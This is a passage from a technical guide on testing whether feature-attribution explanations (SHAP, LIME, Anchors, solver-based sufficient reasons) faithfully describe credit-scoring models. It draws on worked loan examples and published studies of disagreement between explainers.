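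A good ranking can still produce an uneven curve. *CID* (2025), which introduces a way of ranking features from counterfactuals, notes that interactions, correlations and nonlinear effects can all make the curve uneven. In the four-factor loan example, the fastest way to lower the applicant's score is to reset utilization, then the delinquency, then the inquiries. Neither the Shapley attribution nor the single resets gives this order, because the best second step depends on the first.

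Researchers had already found the same problem with text models. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) found that different metrics ranked explanations differently, and proposed judging a metric by its diagnosticity, which is how often it scores a faithful explanation above a random one. This is close to what Barr and colleagues did with shuffled explanations, and a tester can do it on any model simple enough that the correct explanation is known.

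Two metrics can also agree simply because they work in similar ways. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), whose tests remove pixels, found that metrics based on gradual removal tend to rank explainers much as correlation metrics do. It warns that a study can bias its conclusions by choosing a few metrics with similar mechanisms. Reporting comprehensiveness, an ablation curve and a faithfulness correlation may amount to running nearly the same test three times.

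### Choosing a test and a random baseline

A tester should choose a test that fits the claim in the specification, rather than pick from a list of popular metrics. If a notice claims that the decision depended on certain factors, the natural test is comprehensiveness, with a reference near the approval line. If it claims that the factors were enough for a denial, the test is sufficiency. If a lender tells people how far one change in their data would have moved the result, the tester should make that change and compare the actual effect with the stated one. Shapley shares don't predict the effect of such a change, but with about ten grouped factors a tester can compute them exactly and check the explainer's numbers against them.

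The measured effect of changing an input also depends on the scale of the score. A fall of 2 in log-odds lowers a probability of 50 percent to 12 percent, but lowers one of 99.8 percent only to 98.5 percent. Average changes in probability therefore mostly reflect cases that start near 50 percent. On the log-odds scale, a fall of 2 counts equally in every case, which usually suits a lender better. The lender may also want to know how often the reset would have reversed the decision.

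These scores mean little without a comparison. The four-factor applicant has only six possible lists of two reasons, so scoring them all is easy. By the author's arithmetic, a list picked at random averages 6.08 on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. "Delinquency, inquiries", the list with the largest Shapley shares, has the best sufficiency of all six, at 4. Its comprehensiveness of 5.5 is worse than the random average, though without that comparison, 5.5 out of a total of 9.5 might look quite good.

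A tester can run the same check on real notices. A lender with 12 grouped factors and four reasons per notice has 495 possible lists, few enough to score all of them for each denial in a sample of several hundred. The tester can then report where the actual notice falls between the average list and the best one.

To test a full attribution, the tester needs random numbers that resemble real ones. Barr and colleagues drew theirs evenly between 0 and 1, so none was negative. Sithakoul and colleagues did better by drawing theirs from within the range of the explainer's own output. Shuffling each attribution's numbers among the features of the same case is better still, because it keeps the signs and sizes and changes only which feature each number belongs to. A harder comparison is to swap in the explanation of another applicant who received the same decision. If the explainer's own explanations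 do no better than the swapped ones, it may have found the features that matter in general but missed what was specific to the person. In either comparison, the random explanations must go through the same test with the same replacement values.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) shows why the random baseline helps. It tested explanations across groups of different models that predict about equally well. The rank correlation between SHAP's attributions and the model's responses averaged about 0.62 on California housing prices and about 0.3 on wine quality, where eleven chemical measurements are correlated. Random attributions scored about zero, so the wine explanations still contained real information about the models, though much less than the housing explanations did.

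A test report should include enough detail for someone else to repeat the test: the scale of the score, the replacement values, the number and size of the feature sets, the groups of features changed together, the share of rows that broke a validity rule, and the random baseline. *VARSHAP* gives the number of runs and the set size, which many papers omit, but describes its replacement values only as "black" or "uniform". "Black" is a color used in image testing, and a lender cannot tell from it what income the altered applicants had.

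## Proving an explanation right or wrong

A perturbation test examines only the altered rows that the tester generates, so an explanation can pass on all of them and still fail on a row that wasn't tested. For models whose rules translate into logical and arithmetic conditions, a program called a solver can search all possible rows. It either proves that the explanation's claim holds for every row or returns a row where the claim fails.

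Researchers mostly use solvers to check a strict form of sufficiency. Let $d(x)$ be the decision for a row $x$, and let $v$ be the applicant's row. A set of features $S$ is sufficient if

$$x_S = v_S \;\Rightarrow\; d(x) = d(v) \quad \text{for every row } x$$

where $x_S$ means the values that row $x$ has for the features in $S$. In words, the applicant's values for these features settle the decision, whatever the other values are. The set is a sufficient reason if dropping any one of its features breaks this guarantee. The sufficiency score used in perturbation tests sets the other features to one reference profile, while this condition covers every value they could take.

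### A loan tree with three splits

Suppose a lender uses this small decision tree.

1. If utilization is 60 percent or less, approve.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant missed a payment in the past year, decline.
3. Otherwise, if the credit history is shorter than two years, decline. Approve everyone else.

An applicant has 85 percent utilization, a missed payment, one year of credit history and six recent inquiries. The tree doesn't use the inquiries, and its decision is to decline. To check a list of reasons for that decision, the solver looks for a row that has the listed values but leads to approval.

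| Reason list | Approved row with the same listed values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment, short history | Utilization of 40 percent | Wrong |
| High utilization | No missed payment, five years of history | Wrong |
| High utilization, missed payment | None | Sufficient reason |
| High utilization, short history | None | Sufficient reason |
| High utilization, missed payment, short history | None | Sufficient, but longer than necessary |

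The proof for "high utilization, missed payment" is short because the tree has only two routes to approval. One requires utilization of 60 percent or less, and the other requires no missed payment. Each route contradicts one condition on the list, so no approved row can match both conditions.

"High utilization, short history" is just as valid, even though this applicant's path through the tree ends before the history split. A path can also contain a feature that isn't needed for a sufficient reason. If the applicant had no missed payment, the path would pass through all three splits, but the only sufficient reason would be high utilization and short history, because an applicant with both would be declined even with a missed payment. Velmurugan and colleagues used the features on the path as the known answer for trees, but those features are the wrong answer for this claim.

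To find a sufficient reason, the solver starts with all the features and tries to drop them one at a time. If no counterexample appears, the feature stays out. This takes one check per feature, but the result can depend on the order. For example, dropping the short history first leaves "high utilization, missed payment", while dropping the missed payment first leaves "high utilization, short history". A lender that wants consistent notices has to use the same order every time.

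A solver can also find the smallest sets of features whose change could reverse the decision. For the original applicant, one set is utilization alone, and the other is the missed payment and the history together. Every sufficient reason must include at least one feature from each set, because otherwise changing only features outside the reason could reverse the decision.

The Shapley ranking in the four-factor loan example fails the same check. Suppose each factor is either present or absent, and the lender declines anyone who scores 6 or more above the reference profile. Delinquency and inquiries have the largest Shapley shares, but together they add only 5.5, so the solver finds a counterexample: an applicant with both factors but an ordinary history and utilization, whom the lender would approve. The only sufficient reasons combine short history and high utilization with either the delinquency,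 for a total of 7, or the inquiries, for 6.5. No two factors guarantee a denial, so a notice that lists two reasons should not claim that they were sufficient.

### The 2019 audit of LIME and Anchors

A person can follow the routes to approval in a single tree by hand, but for a boosted model the solver has to consider many trees together. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, turned each path of each tree into a condition: "if these tests hold, this tree contributes this number." They added up the contributions to get a score for each class, then used the solver to search for a row that matched the explanation but got a different prediction.

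They used this to audit LIME and Anchors, an explainer that gives if-then rules. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) describes Anchors as looking for the shortest rule with high precision. A rule's precision is the share of matching rows that get the same prediction, which Anchors estimates by sampling. They explained every distinct row in five datasets, using models with 50 trees of depth 3 for each class. The table shows how many explanations had at least one counterexample, and the average number of features in the rules and in the shortest sufficient reasons that the solver found.

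| Dataset | Features | LIME: wrong | Anchors: wrong | Anchors: length | Shortest reason: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 12 | 61.3% | 80.5% | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Lending Club | 9 | 24.0% | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 15 | 94.1% | 99.4% | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| COMPAS | 11 | 71.9% | 84.4% | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| German Credit | 21 | 85.3% | 99.7% | 2.2 | 6.3 |

The number of features needed to determine a decision explains much of this. On German Credit, that number is usually six, so a rule with about two features could hardly ever be enough. On Lending Club, one or two features are usually enough, and Anchors nearly always found them.

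However, the audit tested for a guarantee that neither LIME nor Anchors provides. LIME fits local weights, with no guarantee that its top features are sufficient for the prediction, and Ignatiev and colleagues had to set how many features it listed. When an Anchors rule has 95 percent precision, one matching row in twenty can get a different prediction, and the precision applies only to rows like the sampled ones. The audit counted an explanation as a failure if there was a single counterexample anywhere, even an impossible row. The failure rates therefore do not measure how often the explanations would mislead someone. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) cites later work that counted the matching rows and found a significant chance of a different prediction.

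Some counterexamples are ordinary cases from the dataset. For a small model that classifies animals by type, Anchors explained the classification of a pit viper as a reptile by its lack of hair, milk, teeth and fins. A toad in the same dataset also fits this rule, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The solver's corrected rule has six conditions, including having a tail and no legs.

### Which models a solver can check

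*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) cites fast algorithms for linear models, naive Bayes, decision trees, nearest-neighbor models and models whose output can only rise as a feature rises. Random forests and boosted trees are harder because the number of path combinations can grow exponentially with the number of trees. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes specialized solver methods for both that make the search practical in many cases. Finding an irreducible reason still takes one check per feature, and finding the shortest one is a harder optimization problem.

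Whether a check will finish depends on more than the number of trees. In the 2019 audit, checking an explanation took 0.05 to 0.17 seconds on average for four of the datasets, but 1.33 seconds for German Credit. Repairing a wrong explanation on German Credit took about 8 seconds, or 63 seconds to find the shortest reason. Those models were small compared with many production models, so a lender should time the method on its own model before relying on it.

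For more complex models, Létoffé and colleagues check whether every row in a sample that has the listed values gets the same prediction. This works with any model, including a tabular foundation model, but it proves nothing about rows outside the sample. A list also passes automatically if the applicant is the only sampled row that matches it, which can happen when the list fixes six exact amounts. A report on such a check should include the number of other rows that matched.

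### Can exact Shapley values mislead?

The 2019 audit did not cover SHAP. Starting in 2023, Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva argued that even perfectly computed Shapley values can mislead. They call a feature relevant if it appears in at least one sufficient reason and irrelevant if it appears in none, as with inquiries in the loan tree.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) gives an example of a model with two yes/no features. The task is to explain the model's output of 3 for the row (1, 1).

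| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |

Whenever feature 1 is 1, the output is 3, so feature 1 is a sufficient reason by itself and feature 2 is irrelevant. Now compute Shapley values, with all four rows equally likely. The average output is 2.5. It becomes 3 if only feature 1 is known to be 1, and 3.5 if only feature 2 is. With both, it is 3. Averaging over the two orders gives

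$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(3 - 2.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(3 - 3.5) = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(3.5 - 2.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(3 - 3) = 0.5$$

The feature that settles the output gets zero, and the irrelevant one gets all the credit.

*Explainability is Not a Game*, a later version of the argument, has a more natural example. A college uses a model to predict how many extracurricular activities a student will join. The model predicts one activity for every honors student, whatever their background or field. For an honors student in the sciences, the Shapley value of honors status is 0 if the model predicts 4 activities for rural arts students outside the honors program and 7 for urban ones. If those predictions are 2 and 3 instead, honors status has the largest value, 0.28, even though the model still predicts one activity for every honors student.

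In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) checked all 65,534 non-constant yes/no functions of four yes/no features. In 61.7 percent of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one row. Each function has 16 rows, so the share of individual rows affected is much lower, at about 10 percent. An irrelevant feature had the largest value in only 0.16 percent of rows. These percentages give every function equal weight, and there is no reason to think that trained credit models resemble functions drawn at random from this set.

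Shapley values correctly divide the difference between a prediction and a reference, which is 0.5 in the two-feature example, but they are not meant to identify relevant features in this sense. Feature 1 affects the model but gets zero because it raises the average by 0.5 in one order and lowers it by 0.5 in the other. Feature 2 also affects the model, since it determines whether the output is 0 or 4 when feature 1 is 0.

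Treating class labels as numbers also causes part of the trouble. If we only need to know whether the output is 3, we can score that output as 1 and the others as 0. The Shapley values are then 0.5 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2, as Huang and Marques-Silva would want. But this doesn't always help. One of their yes/no functions outputs 1 when feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of three other features is 1. For a row of four zeros, the other three features determine the output of 0, but feature 1 still has the largest Shapley value, at 0.17 against −0.12 for each of the others.

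Using a fixed reference profile does not prevent this problem either. In the two-feature example, comparing the row with (0, 0) assigns 1 to feature 1 and 2 to feature 2.

The critics go too far when they call Shapley values for explanation fundamentally flawed, because the arithmetic works as defined. But their complaint about how people describe the values is fair. Marques-Silva and Huang quote an influential 2010 paper that says a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a value of zero, and most readers would take that to cover feature 2. A lender who reads a Shapley ranking as a list of the facts that settled a denial can be badly wrong, as the examples show.

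### Shapley values built from sufficient reasons

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), a later paper by the same research group, attributes the problem to the value function, the rule that gives each set of features a number, rather than to Shapley's way of averaging. It proposes keeping the averaging but using a value function that gives a set 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 if it isn't. A feature then gets a score of zero if and only if it is irrelevant. In the two-feature example, feature 1 gets 1 and feature 2 gets 0.

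The four-factor loan shows how much this changes. The two lower rows depend on where the lender draws the line.

| Value function | Short history | High utilization | Delinquency | Inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the score | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Sufficiency, decline at 6 or more | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Sufficiency, decline at 5 or more | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

With the cutoff at 6, history and utilization rank highest, which fits because correcting either one would reverse the denial. With the cutoff at 5, the delinquency and the inquiries are enough by themselves for a denial, and the ranking reverses even though the model and the applicant are the same. That is reasonable for an explanation of the decision, but it would confuse a developer who wants to understand the score. The new values also don't show how far the applicant was from approval.

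Létoffé and colleagues compared their tool for these values, nuSHAP, with SHAP on the same sampled rows from ten tabular datasets. They scored the similarity of the two tools' top five features from 0 to 1, and the dataset averages ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the dataset that averaged 0.84. The low scores show that the two tools measure different things, but not which measure a user needs.

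### What an attribution cannot reveal about a model

A lender might use an attribution to predict what the model would do if the applicant's data changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this is not guaranteed in general to work better than guessing.

Their theorem covers attributions that are complete and linear. An attribution is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the prediction and the reference. It is linear if, in an additive model, each feature's number depends only on that feature's curve. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions.

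The theorem also requires a flexible enough set of possible models. Near the applicant's value of a feature, a model must be able to behave in either of the ways the user wants to tell apart, and it must be able to behave differently elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this condition. Finally, the reference data must include values outside the range the user is asking about.

Under these conditions, any attribution value is compatible with any behavior near the applicant. For example, suppose two models have utilization as their only feature, and both score 0 at the reference utilization of 30 percent and 2 at the applicant's 85 percent. Completeness then forces an attribution of 2 in each. The first model's score rises linearly between those points, while the second's rises to 2.5 at 80 percent and then falls. Lowering utilization from 85 to 80 percent reduces the risk score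 by about 0.18 in the first model but raises it by 0.5 in the second, and someone who sees only the attribution cannot tell which model the lender has.

This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that attributions fail on most real models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten neural networks on each of several standard datasets. They tested how well attribution methods could tell whether slightly raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing on either question. On simple tabular data, plain slopes and LIME could do better, which is expected because the questions are about small changes.

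The experiments did not use boosted trees, and the formal condition does not cover them because it requires sloping pieces, while trees produce steps. But a boosted model can closely approximate the two utilization curves with small steps, so the warning still applies.

Even with this theorem, an attribution still divides the gap correctly, and in a linear model it gives the direction of each effect once we know which side of the reference the applicant is on. The slope gives the effect of very small changes. A lender can also restrict the model so that the risk score never falls as utilization rises, which rules out the second curve. For other cases, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and running the model on the changed rows. A lender that wants to know whether 50 percent utilization would have led to approval needs to run the model only once.

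Attributing a prediction to groups of features may help when features are correlated. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail in this case, even for very simple functions, and gives a positive result for attributions to groups.

### Impossible rows and reasons that are too long

The tester has to decide which rows a proof covers. If it covers every row, a single impossible one can make the guarantee fail. To prevent this, the tester can give the solver the same kind of validity rules as in a perturbation test, such as "credit history cannot exceed age minus 18". These rules leave fewer possible counterexamples, so sufficient reasons often get shorter.

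These rules can also lead to explanations that cite features the model never uses. Suppose a model declines anyone with less than two years of history, and the applicant is 19. Under the rule above, a 19-year-old has at most one year of history, so "age 19" becomes a sufficient reason for the denial. The proof is correct, but a US notice could not list age, because the lender didn't score it. The tester should let the solver choose only among features the model uses.

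Another option is to measure how often an explanation holds instead of guaranteeing that it holds for every row. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) defines sufficiency as the probability that another row drawn from the data gets the same prediction, given that the same explanation applies to it. This measure gives little weight to impossible rows, but also to unusual applicants, who may be the most likely to get a wrong explanation.

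*Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out that the standard guarantee also covers only the decision, not the model's confidence. With a denial threshold of 0.25, a reason can be sufficient even if changing the other features would lower the estimated default probability from 0.86 to 0.26, which is still a denial but close to approval.

Length is the most practical problem. On German Credit, the irreducible reasons in the 2019 audit averaged 9 features and reached 15, well above the four or so considered useful in US guidance. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) shortens reasons by requiring only that the decision stay the same with high probability. Most of the shortened reasons have five to nine features, still too many for a typical denial notice.

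## Comparing explanations across runs, methods and models

A solver can check only some models, and a perturbation test needs a precise claim, so many teams start with the easier step of explaining the same prediction more than once and seeing whether the results agree. They can rerun the same explainer, run a different explainer on the same model, or run one explainer on several equally accurate models. If a rerun gives a different answer, the explainer is unstable. Different explainers may disagree because they measure different things, and explanations may vary across models because the models work differently.

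### Measuring agreement

Suppose two explainers produce these attributions for one declined applicant.

| Feature | Explainer A | Explainer B |
|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Inquiries | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Income | −0.6 | 0.5 |
| Utilization | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Late payments | 0.1 | 0.1 |

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) defines several measures for such a pair. Top-k overlap is the share of the k features with the largest attributions, ignoring sign, that appear in both explanations. For the top three it is 1, because both explanations include history, inquiries and income. Sign agreement counts only the shared features that have the same sign in both explanations. It is 2/3 here, because income raises the risk in one explanation and lowers it in the other.

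Rank correlation compares the order of all the features. Spearman's version uses the difference $d$ between a feature's two ranks, where $n$ is the number of features:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{5 \times 24} = 0.9$$

Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of feature pairs that both explanations rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite order. Only history and inquiries swap places, so $\tau = (9-1)/10 = 0.8$. These scores are high even though the two explanations have different top features and give income opposite effects. A report should therefore include the sign agreement and how often the top feature differs, as well as a correlation.

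### The same explainer, run twice

LIME and Kernel SHAP use random samples, so their numbers change a little on every run. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) measured this on a random forest trained on the Adult income data. Across repeated explanations of the same 120 people, the median rank correlation between two runs was 0.997 for Kernel SHAP and 0.944 for LIME.

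Patel then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band, using six different sets of bands. LIME's attribution for age typically changed with each set, but for four of the six the change was no larger than between two runs on unchanged data. Without the reruns, a tester could easily have mistaken this variation for an effect of the bands. Rank measures can also miss a large change in attributions. Kernel SHAP's attribution for age changed by up to 59 times its usual difference between reruns, yet the median rank correlation never fell below 0.979 and the top three features typically stayed the same.

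Comparing feature rankings can also reveal instability that comparing attribution sizes misses. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) drew a new sample of 100 background rows for each run of Kernel SHAP, while Patel apparently kept the same 40. Background rows supply the values for features that the explainer treats as absent. With a neural network on the Give Me Some Credit data, the top feature differed in 42.9 percent of run pairs. The data has ten features, so the budget of 1,024 feature combinations covers every possible combination, and nearly all of this variation should come from the background rows. The attributions barely changed in size, so several features probably had almost equal contributions and a small shift was enough to reorder them.

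Hwang and colleagues found that replacing the sampled rows with a few cluster averages makes runs agree much more closely, but often on a different answer from the one that the full training data gives. For a decision tree on the same credit data, 89 percent of the explanations that used cluster averages had a top three that differed from the full-data result by more than the study's threshold, compared with 6 percent of those that used randomly drawn rows.

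### Different explainers on one model

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists in 2022. Twenty-two almost always used several explainers on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One data scientist described a loan denial where bankruptcy had a positive contribution in one explanation and a negative contribution in another. Twenty-four thought the raw numbers from different explainers were not comparable, so they looked at the top features, their order and their signs.

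Krishna and colleagues compared six explainers on several datasets, including COMPAS and German Credit. For a neural network on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants. Sampling error cannot explain much of this, because they computed exact Shapley values on COMPAS and increased the other sample sizes until the results settled. The pattern of agreement suggests that the explainers disagree because they measure different quantities. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the case, both report slopes, and they agreed with each other. Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients, which multiply slopes by feature values or distances, also agreed with each other but disagreed with the first two.

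In a separate study, 25 people from universities and companies chose between conflicting explanations. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. An explanation that matches intuition is plausible but may not be faithful to the model. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts at work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two proposed measuring faithfulness.

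*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) describes a diabetes prediction for which SHAP gave the patient's body mass index a negative contribution, while LIME and Integrated Gradients gave it a positive one. All three signs can be correct. Suppose each point of body mass index adds 0.05 to the score, the patient's value is 28 and the average is 32. LIME estimates the slope, which is positive. Compared with the average patient, the contribution is $0.05 \times (28-32) = -0.2$. Compared with a baseline of zero, which some versions of Integrated Gradients use, it is $0.05 \times 28 = +1.4$.

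Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting a difference between two explainers as a real disagreement only if it remains after several checks. Both explainers should explain the same output, such as log-odds, divide the features in the same way, and use the same reference and the same method of replacing features. The tester should also compare each result with a run that uses many more samples.

### SHAP and LIME on 32,581 loan applications

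In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) compared SHAP and LIME on a public credit dataset. Their model combines four boosted-tree models and a neural network through a second, smaller network. They explained its predictions for 100 test applicants with SHAP and 50 with LIME, then ranked the model's 17 inputs by overall importance.

The two rankings share 8 of their top 10 features. Much of this overlap could be due to chance, because two random top-10 lists from 17 features share 5.9 on average, and share at least 8 about 5 percent of the time. The two rankings have only one of their top three features in common.

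Kendall's $\tau$ for the order of the eight shared features is 0.43, which means that 20 of the 28 pairs are in the same order and 8 are reversed. A correlation at least this strong, in either direction, would arise by chance 18 percent of the time, so it is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. With only eight features, $\tau$ would have to reach about 0.64 to be significant. The result is weak evidence of agreement, but it doesn't show that the two orders are unrelated.

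Owning a home ranks first under LIME but eleventh under SHAP, which may again be because the two methods measure different quantities. A LIME coefficient estimates how much owning a home changes the score, regardless of how many applicants own one. The average absolute SHAP value also depends on how common ownership is. In a linear model where 8 percent of applicants own their homes, it is only 0.15 times the coefficient.

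### When the sign changes from one applicant to the next

For each feature, Pratama and Tseng also calculated the share of applicants whose SHAP value had the more common sign. The share was 79 percent for the loan's size relative to income and 76 percent for the lender's loan grade, but only 53 percent for income. They describe income's sign as close to a coin flip, though they accept that interactions explain some of the variation.

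When features interact, the same feature value can have exact Shapley values of opposite sign for two applicants. Suppose the reference profile has an income of $60,000 and a small loan, and that raising income to $90,000 lowers the log-odds of default by 0.2 on a small loan but raises them by 0.6 on a large one. For an applicant who earns $90,000 and wants a small loan, income has a Shapley value of −0.2. For an applicant with the same income who wants a large loan, income contributes −0.2 if we change it from the reference value before loan size and +0.6 if we change it after, so its Shapley value is the average, +0.2.

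Even in a linear model, the sign of a feature's attribution can vary, depending on whether the applicant is above or below the mean. If every extra $1,000 of income lowers the log-odds by 0.02 and the mean income is $60,000, the attribution for income is +0.4 for someone who earns $40,000 and −0.4 for someone who earns $80,000. When about half the applicants earn less than the mean, the more common sign appears only slightly more than half the time, although higher income always lowers the predicted risk.

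A figure of 53 percent is therefore no evidence that the attributions are wrong, but it does rule out general statements such as "income raised the risk of these applicants." To look for errors, a tester can run the explainer several times on the same applicant. If the sign changes between runs, the explainer needs more samples or a fixed background.

### One explainer on equally accurate models

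The five models in Pratama and Tseng's system agree with each other more than SHAP agrees with LIME. Their average top-10 overlap is 0.86 and their average rank correlation ($\tau$) is 0.78. Four of the five are boosted trees, so some of this agreement is unsurprising.

A separate logistic regression gave large coefficients to the interest rate and to a previous default. In the combined model, these features rank twelfth and sixteenth out of 17. Pratama and Tseng attribute this to the loan grade, which already reflects both. The comparison is imperfect because one model is explained with coefficients and the other with SHAP values, and because the logistic regression is less accurate. Still, a notice based on the combined model could correctly leave out a previous default that had influenced the applicant's grade.

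The largest of these comparisons, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026), trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets. It compared the models' SHAP rankings only on cases where all five made the same yes/no prediction. In 35.4 percent of 93,510 comparisons, the correlation between two models' rankings was below 0.5. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. For COMPAS defendants whom both models called high-risk, the main factor was prior convictions in a boosted-tree model and age in the logistic regression.

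Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to the type of model, but the evidence is weaker than presented. The trees and the logistic regression used different SHAP algorithms, which may account for part of the gap. Thackshanaramana also counted predicted probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 as the same prediction. In a controlled experiment, the explanations of boosted trees trained with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000. Thackshanaramana treats this as proof that training randomness plays no part, but the software's default settings involve no random sampling, so each new seed probably produced the same model.

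We should still expect different models to give different reasons. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves this for the simple case of two statistically interchangeable features. Swapping them inside a model leaves its accuracy unchanged but swaps their attributions. For the lender with two nearly identical utilization figures, one model could use the credit bureau's figure and another the internal one, and faithful explanations of these models must differ.

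Differences between explanations can also be trivial. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, trained five models on simulated credit scores from a known linear formula. The average sizes of the true contributions are 37.5 for inquiries, 31.25 for credit history, 25 for utilization and 24 for delinquencies. All five models rank inquiries first and credit history second. Li takes the changes in feature order between models as evidence that no single explanation is valid, but the only change is that two models swap utilization and delinquencies, which are nearly tied.

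### Agreement is not correctness

Two explainers can agree because they share a flaw. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack on LIME and Kernel SHAP that exploits their use of artificial rows. The attacker builds a model that discriminates against real applicants but applies a harmless rule to rows that look artificial. Both explainers can then report the harmless rule, and someone who took their agreement as confirmation could approve a discriminatory model.

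Rawal and colleagues propose a test called AXE that avoids artificial rows. It finds the real cases most similar on the features an explanation names and checks whether the model gives them the same prediction. In their experiments, it detected this kind of attack every time. However, like conditional replacement, it can credit a correlated feature that the model ignores.

Stability is even easier to achieve without correctness. An explainer that outputs "short credit history" for every applicant gives the same explanation on every run and gets the best possible score on the sensitivity metrics that Pereira and colleagues used. It would fail two checks that Sarpong and Commey recommend, which test whether explanations change when the tester replaces the model's learned weights with random ones or retrains the model on shuffled labels. Passing these checks shows only that the explanations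 depend on the model, not that they describe it accurately.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats disagreement between explainers as something developers can control during training. If they do, agreement between those explainers is partly a result of the training and is no longer independent evidence that either is right.

High agreement between explanations of different models can indicate an error. Rawal and colleagues argue that explanations should differ when two models make similar predictions in different ways, a principle they call model relativism. An explainer that gave the same reasons for both utilization models would be wrong about at least one.

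### When disagreement should stop a release

A lender should not send notices whose reasons change when it reruns the explainer. Fixing the random seed makes the notices repeatable, but the reasons still depend on an arbitrary choice of seed. The lender can instead take more samples or, with 12 grouped factors and one reference profile, compute exact Shapley values by scoring 4,096 rows. If two factors are almost tied for the last place on a notice, the lender can list both.

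The team should also stop a release when two programs that are supposed to compute the same quantity still differ after Sarpong and Commey's checks, because at least one of them has an error. If the explainers measure different quantities, the written specification determines which quantity matters, and the team can test the corresponding explanation on the model. In the bankruptcy case, the lender could reset bankruptcy to its reference value and see which way the score moves.

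A notice has to describe the model that made the decision, so a different explanation from another model is not a reason to withhold it. Thackshanaramana suggests sending a case to human review when the average rank correlation across several models is below 0.5. That is a sensible precaution before drawing conclusions about credit or crime in general, but a low correlation doesn't make the explanation of the deployed model false. Comparing models is more useful before the lender chooses one. On the Adult data, for example, the logistic regression often had sex among its top three features, while the boosted trees relied more on marital status and occupation.

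Averaging conflicting attributions is a poor way to reconcile them. Pratama and Tseng rescaled the SHAP and LIME scores to a common range, averaged them and kept the top four features, which account for 72 percent of an applicant's total attribution on average. They concluded that the averaged ranking does not represent a consensus. The earlier linear model shows why. Utilization and late payments have contributions of 2.4 and 0 but raw coefficients of 0.04 and 0.8. Rescaling each pair to run from 0 to 1 turns the contributions into 1 and 0 and the coefficients into 0 and 1. The average is 0.5 for each feature, so late payments get half the credit even though the applicant had none.

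Averaging explanations across runs helps when every run estimates the same quantity, since random errors tend to cancel out. Li recommends combining explanations from a whole set of models, but uses "faithful" to mean close to the true relationships in the data. A combined explanation may help a researcher who studies those relationships, but it can give a declined applicant reasons that the lender's model never used.

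## Checking explanations against domain knowledge

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One model learned readable rules, including a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that this pattern was really in the records, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent patients with asthma home without the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

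The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the team chose logistic regression for use on patients. The regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but its weight was visible and could be corrected. The team knew ways to repair the networks' treatment of asthma, but rejected the networks because it could not tell what other patterns of this kind they had learned.

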